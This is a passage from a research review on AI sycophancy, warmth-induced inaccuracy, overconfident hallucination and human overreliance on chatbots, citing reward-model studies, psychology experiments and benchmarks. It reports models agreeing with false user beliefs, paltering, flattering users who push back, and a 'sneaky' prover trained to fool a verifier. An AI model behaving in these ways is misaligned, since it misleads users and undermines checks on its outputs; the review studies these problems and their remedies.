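Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreeing with the user above correcting them. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one, and for each question generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected them. The answers that went along with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger number increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model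 endorses a false belief, and prove that a penalty of the right size stops the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible. They have not yet trained a model this way, and doing so would require a reliable way to detect agreement.

Meta researchers have since found that people's preference for agreement is fairly weak (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). In Chatbot Arena votes, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, with no difference in the rest. The gap was similar in Anthropic's data, at 10.6 points, but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of the preference came from cases where the user was right, and the researchers point out that agreeing in those cases is not a fault. But when users made invalid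 claims about morality or relationships, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

Raters' instructions and role may explain some of this difference. An Arena voter is usually judging answers to their own question. Shapira and colleagues suspect this makes sycophancy worse, because people who hold a mistaken belief will mark down answers that correct it. They have not tested the idea, but it would apply equally to ChatGPT's thumbs-up button.

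Developers increasingly use a language model instead of human raters, and give it written criteria for what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether such criteria can lead to rewarding agreement with the user. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write the criteria without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

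They then trained Llama 3.2 3B separately on each set of criteria and on a set favouring the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they suppressed it. The gap grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 and was in the same direction for all 20 values. The effect is small given that these values were picked to produce one, and randomly chosen values moved agreement in either direction. Still, nobody had asked for sycophancy, and a developer who read only the name "social harmony" would have had little reason to expect it.

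### Warmth

Training a model to sound friendly can make it less accurate, even without a reward model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models, from Llama-8b up to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers.

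The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to about 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. The increase reported in the paper's abstract is 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length left a gap of 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop for the smallest model on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed most of the loss of accuracy. For three of the models, the researchers also repeated the training with replies rewritten in a cold, direct style.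 The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning by itself does not explain the loss. However, the warm and cold examples may have differed in ways other than tone, and a company could try to train for warmth and accuracy together.

### Length, formatting and indifference to truth

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. In 2024 the organisers of Chatbot Arena added answer length and formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists, to the statistical model that turns votes into rankings. Length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose when these features were held constant. This adjustment can't fully separate style from substance, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Singhal and colleagues, which Wen and colleagues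 cite. A model trained on upvotes from the Stack Exchange question sites learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

A company that trains on such votes may therefore get longer, better-formatted answers along with any real improvement, and its ranking will rise whether or not the answers are really better. Companies can also choose which versions of a model to submit to a leaderboard, which is a separate problem.

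Liang and colleagues tried to measure indifference to truth directly in their 2025 paper *Machine Bullshit*, which builds on Frankfurt's concept. They compare a model's internal probability that a statement is true with whether the model asserts the statement to the user. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means the model's claims depend closely on its beliefs, and one near 1 means they hardly depend on them. A consistent liar would also score near 0, because its claims would be the reverse of its beliefs, which fits Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit.

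Training on human feedback raised the index and increased misleading forms of speech such as paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The result suggests that a model can keep much of its information about what is true while relying on it less in its answers. That problem would differ from a lack of knowledge, and more training data would not fix it. However, the index relies on the assumption that the probabilities a model gives to multiple-choice options are a fair guide to what it "believes" when it writes freely.

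### Rewards that favour true answers

The simplest remedy is to reward correctness, as Wen and colleagues did in their control run, but a reward for correct answers alone still encourages guessing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, published in 2025, Damani and colleagues ask the model to state its confidence with each answer and add a calibration score to the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A correct answer given with full confidence earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer earns −1 at full confidence and 0 at zero confidence.

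Suppose a model's answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model reports 100% confidence, its expected reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If it reports 30%, its expected reward is 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, the highest possible for that answer. More generally, if an answer has a probability p of being right, the model does best by reporting p, and its expected reward is then p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer it rates most likely to be right, so it can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with low confidence.

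In the experiments, training for correctness alone made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved it without reducing accuracy, including on types of questions absent from training. Unlike the abstention rewards tested in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, this method always gives the user an answer, along with a number showing how far to trust it, which helps only if the product displays the number and the reader notices it.

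The method also needs questions with known answers. Mathematics, programming and trivia have many of these, but nobody can automatically mark a summary of a new research paper as right or wrong. For such work, it would help if models wrote answers that a person could check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to do this, using school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger model then learned to write solutions in two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover, for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The researchers repeatedly retrained the verifier on the new solutions, so that it became harder to fool.

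As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, even though the training used the small model's judgments and not theirs. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder for people to check. Wen and colleagues saw a similar result in their control experiment, where the reading model gave more correct answers but poor explanations. Kirchner and colleagues' training for checkable solutions also reduced accuracy somewhat. Their method relied on known answers to train the verifier, so it has not yet been shown to work where nobody knows the answer.

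### From small models to current ones

Most of these experiments used models with three to eight billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Small models are cheap enough to train many times with a single change, which is how Bhattacharjee and colleagues could compare 40 versions of one model. They are therefore useful for testing whether a reward can cause a behaviour, and whether it makes that behaviour more or less common. They don't reliably show how large the effect will be in a commercial chatbot. Results can differ even between small models. In the reanalysis of Wen and colleagues' experiment, a newer model of similar size, with revised prompts, did not show the original decline in accuracy even with the shortened stories.

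Commercial training also combines many rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the factors it considers. An experiment with one reward can't show what happens when several conflict. Model size could increase or reduce sycophancy. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, sycophancy can grow less in a model that knows more facts with certainty, but they also cite earlier studies in which larger models were more sycophantic. Every model that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer lost accuracy, including GPT-4o, so that effect isn't confined to small models.

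More recent models differ widely in how often they agree with users inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, messages written to tempt them into agreeing with a user. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate in all 14, by an average of 7 points. The increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus but 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The users were invented and the messages deliberately tempting, so these are not rates for everyday use. Still, the results show that a capable model can almost completely avoid this kind of sycophancy, at least on this test. The test can't identify which part of a model's training caused the differences. To find out, a developer would have to train a current model with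 and without a particular reward and publish both results.

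## Experiments on how readers judge wrong answers

To find out how many readers accept false answers, psychologists give some people a chatbot whose errors the experimenters control and compare their answers with those of people working alone. In several such experiments, people with the chatbot followed its wrong advice most of the time and felt more confident than people without one, although they were right less often. They resisted wrong advice better when they learned the correct answer after each question or already knew something about the subject.

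### A chatbot that is nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, because language models tend to invent answers to such questions. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong.

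In the first experiment, 314 people either worked alone or could send any question to the chatbot. Those working alone abstained on 36% of the questions, and those with the chatbot on 6%. The chatbot had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people and used stored wrong answers instead of the live model. This time abstention was 44% without the chatbot and 3% with it.

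These two experiments had no penalty for wrong answers, so people had little reason to hold back. Study 2 therefore paid half of its 812 participants according to their answers. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose this scoring rule for models at a threshold of 0.5. Under it, people can expect to gain by answering only if they are more than 50% sure. All participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

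Without payment, access to the chatbot cut the share of questions answered correctly from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. People with the chatbot answered more questions but got fewer right, so its wrong advice must have replaced some correct answers they would have given on their own.

Payment helped only partly. People asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. But they abstained on only 2% of the questions, and their confidence still averaged 73.5. At those rates, someone with the chatbot would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for someone working alone.

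Study 2 explained the payment rule only at the start, so participants may have forgotten it. Study 3 repeated the rule at every question and dropped the confidence ratings, in case the ratings had encouraged guessing. Study 4 also displayed the chatbot's answer automatically, much as search engines now display AI summaries.

| Study | Payment | Abstained, alone → with chatbot | Correct, alone → with chatbot |
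|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the chatbot would weaken the effect of payment on abstention, but they found no significant weakening in any of the three studies. In Studies 3 and 4, payment improved accuracy only for people who had the chatbot. These people probably already knew enough to reject some of its answers, but used that knowledge only when mistakes cost them money. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked the answers up elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from that.

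The experiments can't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the questions and the model so that the advice would be wrong. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions. All three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they often got the others right. Someone who copied their answers might well have beaten the people working alone. No one has tested whether people would abstain as rarely with a chatbot that is usually right.

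### Learning from a chatbot's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people adjust to an adviser's record, and what they need in order to do so. Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards. The adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. The students were told that it might be wrong and asked to think critically.

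The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. It argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation measured how much the students then relied on it.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong option. Among students who were told the right answer after each conversation, an adviser that had been right four times talked 67% out of their correct answer, and one that had been wrong four times talked 21% out of it. Students who got no feedback were no more cautious after four wrong answers in a row. The adviser that had been right talked 38% of them out of their correct answer, and the one that had been wrong talked 48% out of it, a difference small enough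 to be due to chance.

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student was very unsure about. Without feedback, about 90% of students switched to the adviser's answer, whatever the adviser's record. With feedback, 95% switched if the adviser had always been right and 61% if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of students this unsure would have switched by chance, so the adviser still had some influence after feedback had shown it to be wrong four times.

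Students relied heavily on the adviser from the beginning and lost trust only when feedback showed them its mistakes, whereas the researchers had expected trust to start low and grow. By contrast, research on human advice cited by Marcoccia and colleagues usually finds that people move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when moving further would make them more accurate. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

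Students who got no feedback thought the always-wrong adviser was wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. Students who got feedback could tell that an adviser was unreliable but not why. They thought the always-wrong adviser was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been told to mislead them.

An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to deceive, and it isn't wrong every time. But its users rarely get the quick, clear feedback that changed the results in these experiments. Someone who takes career or financial advice may wait years to see the result, and that result could have many other causes. People also tend to ask about subjects they don't know, which makes errors hard to spot.

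### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave propose the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone delegates part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. Their experiments used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

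The researchers built GPT-4o into the survey. For each problem, it randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Using it was optional. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. These figures include the problems for which people had the chatbot but never opened it, nearly half of the total. When they consulted it, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

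Access to the chatbot raised people's overall confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

A second experiment gave some people 30 seconds for each problem. Without the chatbot, they were right 32.6% of the time, compared with 46.9% for people with no time limit. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71.3% of the problems when it was right but only 12.1% when it was wrong. So the chatbot made up for the lack of time, but only when it was right. However, people chose how often to use it, and those who used it more may have differed in other ways.

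In the third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other half, and accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even with pay and feedback, people solved only 45.5% of problems when the chatbot's answer was wrong, compared with 64.2% without the chatbot.

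Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Marcoccia and colleagues varied only payment and saw a modest improvement. When Jones and colleagues varied only feedback, they found that people needed it to adjust to an adviser's record. Feedback probably matters more, although the experiments used different tasks and sums of money. It is also harder to provide, because whoever gives it has to know the right answer.

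Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count every such case as "surrender", a state of mind that the experiments did not observe directly. This groups someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing with someone who copied the answer without reading. The two need different remedies, since a reminder to think would do little for someone who had already thought and been persuaded.

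### What makes a wrong answer convincing

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and much of their persuasive effect comes from the explanation. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, a message stating only which answer was correct persuaded 17% of the students who saw it, compared with 42% for a conversation.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from its explanation. They showed 301 people exam and trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also recorded the model's internal probability for each answer.

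The researchers compared the models' internal probabilities with readers' confidence by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75–78% of the time, but people reading the models' usual explanations rated it higher only 59–60% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations. On the exam questions, people mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy.

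In a second experiment the researchers varied how confident the model said it was ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, which is no real difference. Chatbot Arena's voters may favour long answers because they too find longer explanations more trustworthy.

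Hedged wording such as "I am not sure" made people less confident in the answer. Steyvers and colleagues then worked out what would happen if a model hedged only when its internal probability was low, by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were no better at answering the exam questions themselves, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not supply a better one. Knowing this could still help a reader who can abstain or look the answer up, which this experiment did not allow.

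Fluency has a similar effect to length. According to Radboud University's research page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that users rate an eloquent chatbot that gives wrong information as highly as a curt one that gives correct answers. Users may still have noticed the errors. If eloquence raised the ratings, the errors must have lowered them by about the same amount for the two chatbots to be rated equally.

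A conversational manner can also make people less wary of chatbots. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which they found that a more conversational chatbot weakened people's usual belief that machines lack human intuition and judgment, even when the information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Sundar's explanation is that people see a reply to their own question as tailored to them.

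In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people agreed more with a chatbot's incorrect answers when it was warmer, even though they had fact-checking tools available. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that training a model to be warmer made it less accurate, so warmth may both produce more errors and make readers more willing to accept them.

Politeness may be an exception. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had people take a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot. People with a polite chatbot were less susceptible to its false answers. Politeness, warmth and chattiness are different, so findings about one may not apply to the others.

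### Arguing with the chatbot

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which professionals at the Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back on answers they believed were wrong, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery, a pattern the article calls "persuasion bombing". Jones and colleagues found that, of their advisers' strategies, flattery was the most strongly associated with success. However, they did not assign the strategies at random, so flattery may have been more common in conversations that were already going well.

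By contrast, the older assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested often gave up correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" Because a chatbot may defend a false answer or abandon a correct one, its reaction to a challenge is poor evidence of whether it was right.

### How much knowledge helps

Readers notice some errors, especially large ones. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues had 419 people rate the truthfulness of genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations. People rated the genuine answers as the most truthful, followed by those with minor hallucinations and then those with major ones. Readers are therefore most likely to believe false answers that depart only slightly from the truth.

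Prior knowledge makes it harder to persuade people of falsehoods. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the opening conversations covered questions whose answers the students felt very sure of, rightly or wrongly. When the adviser disagreed with students in the first conversation, it changed 84% of minds if it argued for the truth and 57% if it argued for a falsehood. On the final questions, where the students were least sure, the adviser was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. But knowledge gave only partial protection, since more than half of the students who began with the right answer and high confidence still gave it up.

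*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing against the conspiracy was not consistently more effective. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it did.

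Other results from the same experiments favoured the truth. More of the large changes in belief came from arguments against a conspiracy than from arguments for one, and a later correction reversed the effect of arguments for one. Hearing the case against the conspiracy greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while hearing the case for it had little effect. Telling the model to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

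The evidence that specialists do much better than these participants is thinner and mixed. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) reports on a Purdue University study of 517 programming questions. ChatGPT's answers contained misinformation 52% of the time, but people tended to trust them because they were polite and well written. The error rate is out of date because the study tested a much weaker chatbot than today's. In the study by Wen and colleagues, programming experience also gave students only limited protection against misjudging programs.

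Specialists seem to judge AI answers more reliably when they have the facts to compare them with. Axios describes a Yale study in which first-year medical students used AI-generated drafts to revise their own clinical notes. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long the symptoms had lasted, yet the students generally maintained the quality of their notes. They could check the drafts against what they had already written, much as Illingworth could check a chatbot's incorrect description of his own paper.

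People who know about AI can still miss its errors. Axios also reports that a journalist who covers AI lost his job for publishing AI-invented quotes in a story about a rogue AI agent. A book about how AI reshapes reality contained several invented or misattributed quotes. Both writers had good reason to know that chatbots make things up, but they couldn't identify the false quotes from that general knowledge alone.

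These studies suggest that knowing the particular facts helps more than general familiarity with the field or with AI. None of them gave the same wrong answers to specialists and laypeople, which would test the effect of expertise directly. They also offer little evidence about law, or about how experienced doctors would respond to a chatbot's errors.

### Readers who resist

The averages hide large differences between people. Yazan and colleagues found that whether people check a chatbot's answers depends largely on the person, as some users always fact-checked and others never did. People who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, although this may be because careful people are more likely to seek a second opinion.

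In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who did better on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoy effortful thinking, were less likely to be misled. In the second experiment, about a third of participants used the chatbot at most once, and their accuracy was about the same whether it would have given them right or wrong answers.

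A confident tone can also reduce trust. Witten (2025), in *AAU Research*, describes a master's thesis at Aalborg University in which 24 people asked a chatbot 20 yes/no questions. It answered either confidently ("I'm sure that…") or with doubt ("I think maybe…"). Confident answers generally raised trust, especially in the chatbot's competence. But some people became sceptical when it seemed overconfident, particularly if it couldn't support its answers. One said, "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately." Many participants checked the chatbot against Google's top search result, and often trusted Google more even when both gave the same answer. The study is too small to show how common these reactions are.

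### When following the advice is reasonable

Following a chatbot's advice is often sensible. The fault is overreliance, which means following a system's advice more than its accuracy warrants. An experiment in which the advice is always wrong makes any reliance look foolish, even though participants could not have known in advance that the advice would be wrong.

On the exam questions that Steyvers and colleagues used, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They would have done slightly better by always choosing the model's answer, even though the models were right on only about half of the questions overall. Shaw and Nave likewise say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

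Their first experiment allows a rough estimate of how good a chatbot has to be. If it is right a fraction a of the time, and people go on treating its answers as they did in the experiment, their expected accuracy is

accuracy = 71.0a + 31.5(1 − a)

in per cent. This is higher than the 45.8% that people achieved alone whenever a is above about 0.36. A chatbot that was right only 40% of the time would therefore have helped slightly on these problems, and one that was right 90% of the time would have raised accuracy to about 67%. The problems are designed to catch people out, so the threshold would be higher on questions that people usually get right. It would also be higher when a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as with a drug dose.

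Good average results, however, don't help a reader decide which answers to check. Someone who accepts every answer from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time will accept the 10% that are wrong. A reliable record can even make those errors more convincing. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the most students gave up a correct answer after hearing from the adviser that feedback had shown to be right every time.

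## Measurements of how often confident answers are wrong

Published figures for how often chatbots are wrong vary widely. On one prominent test in autumn 2026, with questions that few non-experts could answer, the "hallucination rates" of leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. These rates differ from the share of answers that were wrong, which was between 14% and 24% for the model with the 59% rate. Other auditors count any serious fault in an answer, or report the number of errors without the number of questions.

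### What the AA-Omniscience test counts

The 4% and the 59% come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built its test of factual knowledge. A program wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It dropped ambiguous questions, and the researchers tried the rest on leading models to make sure the final set was hard. The current version has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis asks each model every question once.

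The model cannot search the web or consult documents. It is instructed to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A second model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For one question, the model must give the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, and 28.0 is incorrect, although a reader unfamiliar with the subject would have no reason to doubt it.

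Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate leaves those questions out:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

It therefore measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. A net score is also calculated as the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for a threshold of 0.5, except that the instructions do not specify the penalty.

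### From the hallucination rate to the share of wrong answers

The 59% rate is for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting at which it reasons longest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Suppose a model with this rate answers 700 out of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the other 300, it answers 59%, or 177, incorrectly and abstains on 123 (ignoring partially correct answers). So 177 of its 877 answers, or about 20%, are wrong.

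This calculation requires the accuracy as well as the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives both for two Google models that were available only to selected users at the time. Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort, had an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%. Gemini 4 Argon had an accuracy of 48% and a hallucination rate of 4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at maximum effort, had a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 48, which implies an accuracy of about 65%. On Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score of 67 implies that it got 12% of the questions wrong, so its hallucination rate was about 57%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, so its accuracy was between about 65% and 79%.

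| Model and effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 65–79% | 59% | 12–21 | 14–24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 50% | 17 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 57% | 12 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 5 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2 | 4% |

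Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5, but a smaller share of its answers are wrong because it can answer more questions correctly, which leaves fewer for it to guess at.

The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose the model in the invented example learns the answers to 100 of the 123 questions on which it abstained. It now gets 800 questions right and 177 wrong, and abstains on 23. Its hallucination rate rises from 59% to 88.5%, because the same 177 wrong answers are now divided by the 200 questions it fails to answer correctly, down from 300. But the share of its answers that are wrong falls from 20% to 18%.

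In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, up from 63.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones than Fable 5, so their net scores were the same.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. A model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%, one of the lowest on the results page.

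Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67, well ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (54) and Gemini 4 Argon (46). With three points deducted, the penalty for a threshold of 0.75, Fable 5.2 (43), Carbon (44) and Argon (42) are almost tied. With nine points deducted, the penalty for a threshold of 0.9, Argon leads with 29, followed by Carbon with 16 and Fable 5.2 with −29. These scores apply different penalties to the same set of answers. A model told about a heavier penalty might abstain more often, but Artificial Analysis would have to rerun the test with stated penalties to find out.

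### Why hard questions overstate everyday error

Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their results carry over to easier or harder questions. The test is deliberately hard. When Artificial Analysis revised it in October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.

Everyday questions are usually easier. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot 1,000 questions about cooking, grammar and well-known history, and it answers 990 correctly. If it guesses wrongly on 59% of the other ten, it gives about six wrong answers, or 0.6% of the total. Its tendency to guess is the same as in the first example, but the share of wrong answers is less than a thirtieth as large. Most chatbots can also search the web, which they can't do in the test.

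Other differences may make errors more common in ordinary use than on the test. Few users tell a chatbot that they would prefer no answer to a wrong one, so it may guess more often. A user may also want several paragraphs, any of which can contain an error, while each test answer is a single name, date or number. Some people, such as specialists, ask mostly hard questions, so the test's figures are closer to their experience than to a casual user's. However, products for specialists, such as legal research tools, need separate tests because they combine a model with a database.

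### Questions about the news

The best-known audit of everyday use is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

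The 45% is a share of all answers, unlike the hallucination rate, but it covers more than false statements. Serious problems with sources, such as a missing or misleading citation, affected 31% of answers. Major problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. These categories overlap because one answer could have several problems. A true statement with a link to the wrong article could count towards the 45%, though a newspaper reader would probably not call it a wrong answer.

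The 20% is hard to compare with the similar share of wrong answers from Claude Opus 5.5 on AA-Omniscience. The journalists judged whole answers to ordinary questions, from chatbots that could search the web, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. Broadcasters also have an interest in how chatbots use their journalism, which is a reason to look at the separate categories instead of relying on the headline figure.

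### Claims that fact-checkers were investigating

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested chatbots on some of the hardest news questions. From February 2026, whenever its reporters were about to publish a fact check, they wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models the question before publishing and again afterwards. In five months they found 39 major errors.

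Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok described a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as footage of Tel Aviv under attack. When asked about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, ChatGPT said it matched footage that an Israeli outlet first posted on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. As with the 27% in Illingworth's summary, the precise details made the answer look as if it had been checked. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error, dismissing real footage of a market fire as AI-generated.

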